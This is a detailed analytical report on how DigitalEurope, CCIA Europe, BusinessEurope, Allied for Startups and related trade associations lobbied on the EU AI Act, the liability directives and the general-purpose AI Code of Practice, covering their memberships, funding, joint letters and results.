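# DigitalEurope's coalition work with CCIA Europe, BusinessEurope and other industry groups on AI

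## The associations, their members and the AI Act

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association that represents the digital industry to lawmakers. Its members are companies and other associations. Since 2021, one of its main subjects has been the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. CCIA Europe, BusinessEurope, Allied for Startups and the German association Bitkom also lobbied the EU institutions on the Act, sometimes through joint letters. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, did not always agree with these groups.

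### Six associations

In a reply to its critics, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) counted 120 companies and 43 national trade associations as members, and more than 56,000 businesses represented through them. The companies include SAP, Airbus, Apple and Google. A company can join without a European head office, but DIGITALEUROPE's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023) require it to have a centre of operations in at least one European country and a significant place in the "digital and digitally transforming" industries. "Digitally transforming" covers many industries. The 14 members that joined in 2025 include Renault, the tank maker KNDS, the hearing-aid maker Sonova and the bank JPMorgan, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2025), a budget paper for the membership.

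According to the same paper, the association expects €10.1m of income in 2026, including €7.4m in membership fees. Most of the rest is project money and event sponsorship. It prices two full memberships at €110,000, or about €55,000 each. All corporate members pay the same fee, so 120 of them would bring in about €6.6m. By this rough estimate, companies supply close to nine tenths of the fee income and national associations supply the rest.

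Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has described DigitalEurope as a "Big Tech" lobby. DigitalEurope calls the description incorrect and says large technology companies are "a small part of a broad membership base". This is plausible by number of members. However, a lobbying disclosure filed with the U.S. Senate describes the association as representing leading US and EU firms, mentioning the US firms first.

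The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an American association with its head office in Washington, and CCIA Europe is its Brussels branch. Companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, are members directly rather than through national associations.

BusinessEurope's members are national business federations from every sector, including the German industry federation BDI and the French employers' federation MEDEF. It has 41 members, according to *Businesseurope*, a page on TobaccoTactics, a site that tracks tobacco lobbying. BusinessEurope says they represent 20 million companies in 35 countries. Unlike the technology associations, it also has a formal role representing employers in the talks with trade unions that the EU treaties provide for.

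Bitkom is Germany's digital association and a member of DigitalEurope. Its *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025) counts 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024, including more than 1,300 mid-sized firms and about 750 startups. Startups can join for €100 a year. Of the members, 82.7% have their head office in Germany and 6.3% in the United States. The US group comes to about 144 companies, more than DigitalEurope's entire corporate membership.

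Two further groups represent smaller firms. Allied for Startups is a federation of startup associations. The German startup association, which has about a thousand members, lists seven memberships in the German lobby register, including Allied for Startups and the carmakers' association VDA (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The German campaign group LobbyControl calls Allied for Startups a "Big Tech front group". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance brings together national and regional associations of small digital companies and competes with the other groups to speak for those companies.

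Lobbyists declare their spending in the EU Transparency Register, a database that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council run jointly. The figures need to be read with care because registration is voluntary, registrants report amounts in bands, and nobody can fine them for errors. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), one complaint from campaigners in 2025 led to €47.7m of changes, and nearly all of that amount was removed because registrants had declared too much. LobbyControl also reports that Allied for Startups under-declared its spending for years and had to correct its entry.

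The register figures in the table below cover three of the six associations and come from the LobbyFacts entries *BUSINESSEUROPE*, *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* and *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory run LobbyFacts, which archives the register. The figures for CCIA and Allied for Startups are years old and a poor guide to present spending. Signumi's company database page *European DIGITAL SME Alliance* gives accounts and staff numbers for the small-firm alliance. Only the amounts marked "EU lobbying" are register declarations, so the rows do not form a ranking.

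| Association | Members | Money | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope | 120 companies, 43 national associations | €10.1m total income (2026 budget) | €8.5m staff costs (2026 budget) | DIGITALEUROPE |
| BusinessEurope | 41 national business federations | EU lobbying: at least €6m (entry of May 2026) | 31 full-time lobbyists (entry of December 2024) | LobbyControl; LobbyFacts |
| CCIA | Technology companies | EU lobbying: €400,000–499,999 (2018) | 4 full-time lobbyists (2018) | LobbyFacts |
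| Allied for Startups | Startup associations | EU lobbying: €100,000–199,999 (2020) | Equivalent of 3 full-time lobbyists (2020) | LobbyFacts |
| Bitkom | 2,286 companies | Fees, from €100 a year for startups | 106 employees | Bitkom |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Associations of small digital firms | €1.4m gross margin (2024) | Equivalent of 20 full-time staff (2024) | Signumi |

DigitalEurope was among the ten biggest declared lobby spenders in an analysis of the digital industry, according to The Brussels Times' 2025 article *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. BusinessEurope stands out more for its access to the Commission. LobbyControl counts around 600 high-level meetings between the two since 2014, more than for any other lobby group.

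### One company, several memberships

These bodies overlap partly because of membership rules. Under its statutes, DigitalEurope admits a company only if the company belongs, or is about to belong, to at least one of DigitalEurope's member associations in a country where the company has major operations. Every corporate member is therefore represented in DigitalEurope both directly and through a national association.

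Amazon is a member of DigitalEurope, according to The Brussels Times, and in Germany it belongs to Bitkom, which is itself a DigitalEurope member. It also belongs to CCIA and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. Amazon lobbies under its own name as well, with a declared budget that LobbyControl puts at €9m a year, nearly as much as DigitalEurope's whole income.

SAP, the German software company, also belongs to DigitalEurope both directly and through Bitkom. Bitkom is a member of the BDI, which is a member of BusinessEurope. SAP and Amazon therefore both have a distant stake in BusinessEurope's positions without being members. The clearest difference between the two companies is that only Amazon is a member of CCIA.

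LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, compiled from the EU register, lists the associations tied to 20 leading companies. They include techUK and the German electrical industry's ZVEI, both members of DigitalEurope, and the Dutch employers' federation VNO-NCW, a member of BusinessEurope.

A joint letter with ten signatures may represent fewer than ten separate interests, because the same company may belong to four of the associations that signed it. Membership does not show how a company voted, so that company may have opposed the letter in all four and lost.

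### How an association agrees on a position

DigitalEurope does this work in policy groups, to which members send their own staff. Under the by-laws, members should try to resolve their differences. A position has consensus if no more than 10% of the votes cast in the group are in sustained opposition. Objectors may have their dissent recorded internally, but not in the published paper. If opposition is above 10% but no more than a third, the position passes as a "broad majority", and objectors are entitled to have their reservations noted in the published text, in wording approved by the director general. If opposition is above a third, there is no common position, but staff may write a paper that sets out the conflicting views and the reasons for each.

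Members also promise to maintain their opposition only where a "highly important interest" of their own is threatened, and they must give their reasons in writing. A group of members may publish its own position in DigitalEurope's name if it does not contradict the association's general principles and other members have had time to object.

DIGITALEUROPE describes its system as a strict "one member, one vote policy". The policy groups work this way, but the general assembly, which elects the board and approves broad policy positions, does not. There, companies and national associations vote as two blocs of equal weight, and a decision normally needs two thirds of each, so the national associations can block anything the companies want. In a policy group that every member attended, the associations would hold 43 of the 163 votes (26%), enough to prevent consensus but too few to stop a broad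 majority. Attendance varies, and a member may send "any reasonable number" of staff to a group even though it has only one vote there. A firm with a large Brussels office can therefore do more of the drafting than a firm with one lobbyist, whatever fee each pays.

Bitkom drafts its positions in more than 100 committees, and any member may send people to them. Each full member has one vote, regardless of its size or fee. BusinessEurope's members are themselves federations, and each has to reconcile its own companies' positions first. According to *Business Europe*, a page by the lobbyists' association AALEP, one or more of these federations often take the lead on a subject and report back to the rest.

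A broad membership limits what an association can ask for. DigitalEurope, for example, represents both developers of large AI models and firms that build on them. A proposal to make the developers give those firms more documentation would shift a burden from one group to the other, so some member's highly important interest would be at stake whether a paper supported or opposed it. A request for a later deadline or fewer overlapping reports harms no member. Such requests get through the procedure easily, and one would expect them to fill the common papers. When DigitalEurope asked its members to rank their priorities for 2026, the EU's package to simplify digital law came first with 87 votes, ahead of the implementation of the AI Act with 66.

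The by-laws state that the rule exists to produce "meaningful, and not lowest common denominator, positions", and letting a majority override a tenth or even a third of the votes does give the association some room to take such positions. But the by-laws also require members to keep draft papers confidential, even for two years after they leave, so an outsider cannot tell whether a DigitalEurope paper without a minority note was unanimous or passed over the objections of a tenth of the group.

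### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and AI that manipulates people into harming themselves. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet strict conditions. A third group is subject to disclosure rules, under which chatbot users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine and deepfakes must be labelled. Most other AI systems face almost no new obligations.

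The Act classes a system as high-risk because of either its use or its connection to a regulated product. It lists sensitive areas of use, among them recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless its developer can show that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. AI that is a safety component of a lift, a machine or a medical device, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if existing product-safety law requires an outside inspection. Annex I of the Act lists those laws in two sections. The Act's duties apply directly under Section A and through the sector's own law under Section B.

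The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must run a risk-management process, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before the sale, it must also assess whether the system conforms to the Act. Companies that use such a system have fewer duties.

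Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other firms' products. Their makers must document the model, give technical information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply.

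### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, then each agree on their own version. The Council normally needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from the three institutions work out a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve it.

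The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the trilogues ended in a deal that December. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models; the Council and the Parliament added them during the legislative process.

Lobbyists have different opportunities to influence a law at each stage. The Commission consults while it drafts. Before it proposed changes to the EU's digital laws in November 2025, it held five "reality check" workshops, and LobbyControl counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. In the Parliament, associations write amendments and look for members to table them. DIGITALEUROPE lists among its 2025 successes that members of the legal affairs committee tabled eight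 of its 13 amendments to a law on sustainability rules.

The Council is harder to reach from Brussels because governments form their positions at home, where national associations can lobby them. DigitalEurope's statutes give it the mission of working with the member states "through our national trade associations", and Bitkom declares in the German lobby register which EU proposals it has discussed with federal politicians.

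After the Act was adopted, the Commission still had to write guidelines, and European standards bodies had to turn the high-risk duties into technical specifications. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the AI omnibus, which passed the Parliament and the Council by mid-2026 and delayed or reduced some of the duties.

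## The shared position and who signed which letter, 2022 to early 2025

Between December 2022 and January 2025, trade associations published at least eleven joint letters on the AI Act and on two related proposals about liability for harm. The signatories changed from letter to letter. In the letters on the Act, they repeatedly asked for four things: regulation of risky uses of AI rather than the technology, a short list of high-risk uses, no repetition of duties from other laws, and freedom for companies to divide their responsibilities by contract.

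### The common case

By the associations' reasoning, the law should apply to risky uses of a language model, not to the model itself. If a model can both write advertising copy and rank job applicants, the law should cover the ranking, because only that use is likely to keep someone from getting a job. In its 2023 press release *AI Act*, CCIA Europe described such models as "basic building blocks" and warned that strict rules for them would not last.

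This argument assumes that a firm building a high-risk system can learn enough about someone else's technology to meet its own duties. Twelve manufacturers' associations doubted this. In *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), a paper on the EU's common framework for product-safety law, they wrote that often only the supplier of an embedded AI system can prepare the technical documentation.

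Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In the Commission's draft, every system with a listed use had to meet the full set of duties, however minor its role. The associations wanted lawmakers to list only "truly high-risk" uses.

The groups all complained that the AI Act duplicated other laws, but they disagreed about which laws mattered most. Manufacturers were concerned about product-safety law. A maker of medical devices, for example, already has to manage risks and document its product under that law. If the two laws define a "substantial modification" differently, a software update could require a new assessment under one and not the other. The internet companies' associations were more concerned about the EU's rules on privacy, copyright, online platforms and political advertising.

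The groups that asked for freedom of contract also had different interests. DigitalEurope's *The AI Act* (2022) asked that companies be free to allocate responsibilities among themselves "when relevant". The manufacturers wanted each duty to go to the firm best placed to fulfil it. CCIA Europe and its partners asked that developers of general-purpose models be allowed to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others do with a model. That would mainly protect the developer. A small customer can rarely renegotiate a large supplier's standard terms, so freedom of contract benefits the supplier more.

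### The letters in order

DigitalEurope wrote to the member states on 5 December 2022, as the Council prepared to adopt its position. Of its 41 national associations at the time, 29 signed the letter, but Bitkom did not. The signatories took a friendly tone and said the Council's work had already made the draft clearer. They asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and wanted some to start before the law applied to measure its effects on business. They also wanted a single contact point in each country and warned of conflicts with the rules on machinery and medical devices.

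On 23 February 2023, fourteen organisations addressed a joint statement to the Parliament, where the lead members were still working on a compromise text. BusinessEurope signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), published by Insurance Europe, alongside BSA (the Business Software Alliance) and ITI (the Information Technology Industry Council), two technology associations with many American members. The other signatories included carmakers, insurers, retailers and medical-technology firms. Besides the common requests, the signatories asked for a definition of AI in line with the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and urged the Parliament to take more time.

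The next group, 15 associations led by CCIA Europe, published its *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) on 29 September, days before a negotiating session between the institutions. Two of the paper's eight requests were new, one to support open-source AI and the other to take care not to ban legitimate "biometric categorisation" (software that sorts people by physical features).

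In October the associations also wrote about the Product Liability Directive, a law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products even when they are not at fault. The EU was extending it to software, including AI. DigitalEurope's *Product Liability Directive* (2023), a joint letter of 20 October, warned of a "litigation culture" that would push companies to settle weak claims. CCIA Europe and seven others followed six days later with *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023). Both groups objected to easing the claimant's burden of proof and to broad disclosure of evidence. The CCIA group asked for more on behalf of software makers, such as an end to liability once a program passes its expected lifetime.

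By late November, the AI Act negotiators were stuck on foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. DigitalEurope and 32 national associations, now including Bitkom, published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) on 23 November. They backed the governments that wanted to limit the duties on these models to transparency. They also opposed a separate class of "high-impact" models, arguing that nobody could measure impact.

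Six groups followed on 27 November with *AI Act* (2023) from DOT Europe, a Brussels association of internet companies. They disliked the same proposals but were less categorical about thresholds, and asked that any technical measure reflect the scientific consensus and come after a consultation. Three days later, five of the six joined AFNUM, a French digital-industry association, and six virtual-reality groups in *Industry urges further discussion on biometric categorization in the EU AI Act* (2023). They feared that a ban aimed at police use would also cover software that lets shoppers try on glasses or clothes on screen.

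By the next statement, on 17 January 2025, the Act was in force and the groups were now complaining about its implementation. BSA (2025) announced that it was leading the call with seven other organisations. They argued that the draft Code of Practice went beyond the Act, especially on copyright, and that the Commission was rushing it. Stieffatre also reports, in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*, that they objected to a separate AI liability law, which they thought might not be necessary.

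BSA's announcement does not name the other signatories. Contexte's *Pour les lobbys de la tech, l'application du règlement sur l'IA* (2025) identifies CCIA Europe and DOT Europe, and the Slovak association SAPIE confirms its own signature in *Joint letter on the EU AI Act*. The manufacturers' association Orgalim posted the text as *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), so Orgalim is probably the fifth signatory. That leaves three unidentified, and DigitalEurope or BusinessEurope could be among them.

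On 29 January 2025, twelve associations asked the EU to withdraw the AI Liability Directive (MedTech Europe, *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, 2025).

### Separate coalitions, shared members

The last column of the table names the national associations that also signed an AI Act letter with DigitalEurope, in December 2022 or November 2023.

| Date | Subject | Signatories | Shared with DigitalEurope's AI Act letters |
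|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Dec 2022 | AI Act | DigitalEurope, 29 national associations | All 29 |
| Feb 2023 | AI Act and product safety | Orgalim, MedTech Europe, COCIR (medical imaging), APPLiA (home appliances), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden machinery), Euralarm (fire safety), five other manufacturers' associations | None |
| 23 Feb 2023 | AI Act | BusinessEurope, BSA, ITI, ACEA (carmakers), CECIMO, EGMF, Euralarm, EuroCommerce (retail), Insurance Europe, MedTech Europe, AFNUM, Infobalt (Lithuania), LIKTA (Latvia), SEPE (Greece) | AFNUM, Infobalt, SEPE |
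| 29 Sep 2023 | AI Act | CCIA Europe, AmCham EU (American Chamber of Commerce), BSA, DOT Europe, ITI, European Tech Alliance, eco and BVDW (Germany), ASIC and AFNUM (France), SAPIE, ZPP and Digital Poland (Poland), Anitec-Assinform (Italy), Infobalt | AFNUM, Anitec-Assinform, Digital Poland, Infobalt |
| 20 Oct 2023 | Product liability | DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope, APPLiA, COCIR, Ecommerce Europe, EFPIA (pharmaceuticals), Eurochambres, EuroCommerce, European Justice Forum, Insurance Europe, MedTech Europe, Orgalim | None |
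| 26 Oct 2023 | Product liability | CCIA Europe, AmCham EU, BSA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, ITI, ESIA (semiconductors), AFNUM | AFNUM |
| 23 Nov 2023 | AI Act, models | DigitalEurope, 32 national associations | All 32 |
| 27 Nov 2023 | AI Act, models | CCIA Europe, BSA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco, ITI | None |
| 30 Nov 2023 | AI Act, biometrics | CCIA Europe, BSA, DOT Europe, eco, ITI, AFNUM, six virtual-reality groups | AFNUM |
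| 17 Jan 2025 | AI Act, implementation | BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, SAPIE, probably Orgalim, three unidentified | Unknown |
| 29 Jan 2025 | AI Liability Directive | CCIA Europe, AmCham EU, BSA, DOT Europe, ITI, APPLiA, EFPIA, MedTech Europe, Orgalim, SPCR (Czech Republic), ZPP, AFNUM | AFNUM |

No letter with a complete list of signatories names both DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe. DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope signed one together, the product liability letter of 20 October 2023, whose signatories are listed in Insurance Europe's *Product Liability Directive* (2023). That letter concerns a law that covers AI as one kind of software. No AI Act letter in the table names both DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance is on none of the complete lists.

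National associations more readily signed letters with different groups. AFNUM signed seven of the eleven letters, joining DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope and CCIA Europe at different times. Four of the 15 associations in CCIA Europe's September group signed DigitalEurope's November letter eight weeks later. In April 2025, ten of the national associations that had signed the November letter signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025) without DigitalEurope. BSA and ITI signed both BusinessEurope's February letter and letters from CCIA Europe.

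The call to withdraw the liability law drew signatories from both of the October 2023 coalitions. Six of the twelve had signed CCIA Europe's product liability letter and four had signed the rival one. DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope did not sign the call.

These lists suggest a division of labour. DigitalEurope brought in national associations, which have access to their own governments, and addressed its first letter to those governments. BusinessEurope joined with sectors that use AI and wrote to the Parliament. CCIA Europe worked with other associations of technology companies and wrote to the negotiators from both institutions. But each association may simply have asked its usual partners to sign. DigitalEurope can collect 30 signatures from its own members, whereas CCIA Europe, whose members are companies, has to look for co-signatories elsewhere.

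The two letters on foundation models have no signatory in common, but their wording suggests contact between the groups behind them. Both state that EU copyright law already contains "provisions that can help address AI-related copyright issues", in a 29-word passage that is identical except for a comma. Two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. The second group may have copied it from the first letter, which was four days old, or the two secretariats may have exchanged drafts. A company that belongs to both DigitalEurope and CCIA, as Amazon does, could also have supplied the passage to each.

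Confirming a division of labour would require emails in which the secretariats agree who approaches whom, minutes of a joint planning meeting, or drafts with another association's edits. Such documents rarely become public. The EU's access-to-documents rules cover what the institutions hold, so a request to the Commission can produce an association's messages to officials but not its messages to another association.

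### What the 2024 Act gave them

The associations lost on the principle they cared about most, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply whatever the use. The Act also uses a computing threshold to single out the most powerful models, although DigitalEurope had argued that no such class could be measured. The duties on all other models are fairly close to the transparency rules that DigitalEurope had been ready to accept, but they include copyright duties that went against the requests of both November groups.

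The list of high-risk uses did not get shorter either. It now includes pricing for life and health insurance, which was not in the Commission's draft and Insurance Europe had an obvious reason to oppose. However, lawmakers added an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Civil society groups fought the exemption. According to Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, "Big Tech and other industry players" had lobbied for it. It has much the same effect as a shorter list would have had, and is probably the associations' largest gain.

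The 2024 text let manufacturers combine the Act's paperwork with their existing product files, but machinery and medical devices still had to satisfy both the Act and the existing product rules. DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) still objected to this duplication, which it called a "double or even triple layer".

The law gave contracts a limited role. Providers cannot sign away their legal duties. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. A developer that clearly rules out high-risk uses does not have to hand over documentation to a firm that later turns the developer's system into a high-risk one. This is close to what CCIA Europe's group had asked for.

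Several smaller requests also match provisions in the Act. Its definition of AI closely follows the OECD's. It requires every member state to have a sandbox and a single contact point, and it exempts open-source models from some documentation. The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and the Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are merely ancillary to another commercial service. The preamble's example of such a feature is very similar to the virtual try-on in the letter of 30 November.

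None of these matches shows that a letter changed the text. The Commission's draft was already based on risk and provided for sandboxes, and some governments wanted lighter rules for models before DigitalEurope wrote to support them. The associations were not satisfied with the final text. CCIA Europe (2024) called the member states' approval of it an important step, but said that many of the rules "remain unclear".

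### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the revised Product Liability Directive. It covered fault-based claims, in which a person suing over harm from an AI system normally has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. This is hard if nobody outside the company can see how the system works. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume the causal link unless the defendant disproved it, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

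Industry opposed these ideas from the start. Before the Commission published the proposal, CCIA Europe and eight other associations asked it in a letter not to shift the burden of proof for all AI applications. BusinessEurope said in *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* that the new rules on proof amounted to "guilty until proven innocent".

In their January 2025 withdrawal letter, twelve associations argued mainly that the EU should see how the new Product Liability Directive worked before adding further rules. The directive had only just entered into force, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The associations also argued that national liability law already covers AI, and that the proposal would disrupt the contracts that divide liability between companies in a supply chain.

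In support, they cited an early appraisal by the Parliament's research service, which had found the Commission's impact assessment unclear on how the two liability laws fitted together. They did not mention the service's longer study from September 2024, which recommended a wider law that would also cover general-purpose AI and other software.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, 13 days after the letter. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. A week later, a Commission official told a parliamentary committee that the main cause was difficulties with the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Axel Voss, the German member who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, blamed industry lobbyists.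 PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* quotes him as saying that "Big Tech firms are terrified" of being held accountable.

The timing does not settle who was right, because the Commission does not write a work programme in 13 days and may have made the decision before the letter arrived. The letter was probably timed for the hearing that the Parliament's legal affairs committee held on the proposal the next day. The proposal also faced opposition inside the Parliament. WKO (2025), the Austrian chamber of commerce, reported that a draft opinion from the internal market committee effectively rejected the proposal, and in May the committee called it premature and unnecessary.

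However, "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, because the Parliament had not yet voted and Poland, which then chaired the Council, wanted to continue. If lobbying did matter, more than two years of it probably had more effect than one letter. Records of who met the Commission while it was drafting the work programme would be better evidence of any influence. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

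The signatories presented withdrawal as good for European competitiveness. Nannini (2025) argues the opposite in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*. Without common rules, a company that sells AI across the EU faces 27 national systems of fault liability. A large firm from outside Europe can pay lawyers in each country, but a startup expanding from one market to the next often cannot. The directive would have reduced this problem without removing it, since it set only minimum rules and let member states keep laws more favourable to victims. The revised Product Liability Directive also harmonises claims over defective products, including software. It does not cover claims that somebody was careless in using an AI system that was not itself defective, so those claims still fall under 27 different national laws.

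## Small firms and the duties of large model makers

All the associations said they wanted to protect small firms, but they disagreed about whether duties on general-purpose AI models would help. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted the EU to regulate large model makers, so that their small customers would not be held responsible for the models. DigitalEurope and Allied for Startups wanted few duties on model makers of any size, because some are young European companies.

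### Customers and newcomers

Few small firms can afford to train a large model, so most pay for access to somebody else's. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, apparently from 2022, argued that putting all the duties on these customers would be expensive at best. At worst, they could not comply, because they cannot see the training data or vouch for how the maker managed risks. The paper also argued that checking each model once, before sale, costs less overall, because a handful of companies make the models and hundreds build on them.

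The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made a more specific proposal, *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, days before the final negotiations in December 2023. Germany, France and Italy had just suggested that makers of foundation models regulate themselves. The alliance welcomed self-regulation for startups and medium-sized companies but wanted an outside body to assess the models of large, dominant makers. It suggested measuring size by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. It took this approach from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

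Six weeks earlier, Allied for Startups had argued against model duties in *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* (2023). It said that a general-purpose model has no specific purpose, so a startup could not use purpose to judge whether the model was risky. It also said that the duties would make it harder to enter the market, and that a required summary of training data would be unworkable and duplicate copyright law. It cited a December 2022 survey in which 45% of startups considered their own system to be general-purpose AI.

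That figure depends on a definition that lawmakers had not settled. Many startups sell translation or image-recognition software that they might reasonably have called general-purpose in 2022, but the final Act's duties apply to the makers of the underlying models. The argument about barriers to entry is stronger against the Parliament's plan, which covered every foundation model, than against the alliance's, which would have exempted newcomers until they became large. A version of it still applies to the alliance's plan, because a dominant maker could pass its compliance costs on to small customers.

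DigitalEurope's objection that nobody can measure a model's impact is partly right. Computing power measures the effort that went into a model, and a later model may do as much with less computing. But a legal threshold only has to be a usable approximation, and regulators can count computing operations. The objection is even weaker against a threshold based on user numbers, which the EU already uses for online platforms.

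### A 50-person firm and a purchased model

Suppose a company with 50 employees buys access to a large language model and builds a product that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people.

The company must write a technical file that describes the product's purpose and design, how it used the purchased model, how accurate the product is and, where relevant, the training data. Its other duties as provider include running a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. It can do much of this alone, such as testing whether the product ranks women below equally qualified men and writing instructions for recruiters.

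Only the model maker knows what text it trained the model on, what it filtered out and which tests the model failed. The maker also decides when to update the model, and an update could immediately make the accuracy figures of a company that builds on it wrong. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that downstream firms lack the access and resources to deal with every risk.

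The table shows how each proposal would have divided the work.

| Proposal | The 50-person firm | The model maker |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | All high-risk duties | No duties specific to models |
| Council, December 2022 | All high-risk duties | High-risk requirements, adapted later by the Commission, unless the maker ruled out high-risk uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All high-risk duties | Risk management, data checks and documentation, whatever the use |
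| DigitalEurope, November 2023 | High-risk duties, divided by contract | Transparency |
| DIGITAL SME, December 2023 | Duties based on the risk of the application | Outside assessment for dominant makers, none for small ones |
| Final Act, 2024 | All high-risk duties | Documentation and copyright duties; safety duties for the largest models |

Descriptions of the Council's version differ. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Czech presidency proposed that general-purpose AI with high-risk uses meet all the high-risk obligations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) mentions only some of them and criticises the Council for leaving the hard questions to the Commission. The exception may have mattered more than this difference. The Mozilla Foundation objected that it would let a maker escape responsibility with "a boilerplate legal disclaimer". One sentence in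 the maker's terms of service would have returned all the duties to the 50-person firm and denied it permission to sell its product.

Under the final Act, the firm carries every high-risk duty, but the maker has to help. The maker must tell the firm what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data. It describes its methods for detecting bias in that data in a separate file that only the authorities can request. This is a serious gap for a company selling recruitment software. If the model is open-source and below the threshold for systemic risk, the maker does not have to give the firm any of this information, although the firm can then examine the model directly.

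The firm can ask for more in its contract. The Parliament had wanted to make unfair terms on such matters unenforceable if a supplier imposed them on a small company, but the final Act only lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms.

The safety duties start at 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The Act's criteria for doing so include the alliance's other two measures of size, the numbers of business users and end users. The Act does not require the outside assessment before sale that the alliance wanted. The makers do their own testing, and the 50-person firm has no automatic right to the results.

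### Allied for Startups and the Code of Practice

The argument resumed in 2025, when independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice for model makers. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, dated 3 April 2025 on the group's website, called for a simpler text and more legal clarity for companies that modify models.

The two copies of *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* also differ by one signatory. Each lists 15 organisations, but the Allied for Startups copy includes Danish Entrepreneurs, while the Czech copy has the French association Numeum instead. Nine of the signatories on the Allied for Startups copy, including Bitkom, had signed DigitalEurope's letter of November 2023, compared with ten on the Czech copy. Although Allied for Startups presented the statement as its own, most signatories on both lists were national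 digital associations, several of which have large companies as members.

On 26 May, Allied for Startups posted a second statement, this time with CCIA Europe, BSA, DOT Europe, ITI and five others. In EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), the groups objected to "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments". Eighteen months earlier, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for almost the same requirement on behalf of small firms.

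The final Code, published in July 2025, still provides for outside evaluators of the most powerful models, with exceptions. The Commission's accompanying guidelines met much of the April request on modified models. As a rule of thumb, a company that adapts a model becomes a model maker only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than the 50-person firm would use.

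According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were among the first to sign, alongside Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused. The two European signatures are some evidence against the fear that the rules would shut out European model makers, but they do not show that compliance is inexpensive, since a maker has the same legal duties whether or not it signs.

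### Who pays for Allied for Startups

Allied for Startups says little about its funding in its public descriptions of itself. *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* describes a network that grew from 14 to more than 40 members but names no funders. The group's 2020 register entry on LobbyFacts names none either. The register covers what trade associations spend on lobbying, not who pays for it. *The Power of our Community* lists members, friends, partners and affiliations under separate headings, which do not by themselves show who gives money. In early 2026, Allied for Startups announced partnerships with the HR company Deel and the Spanish firm Shakers.

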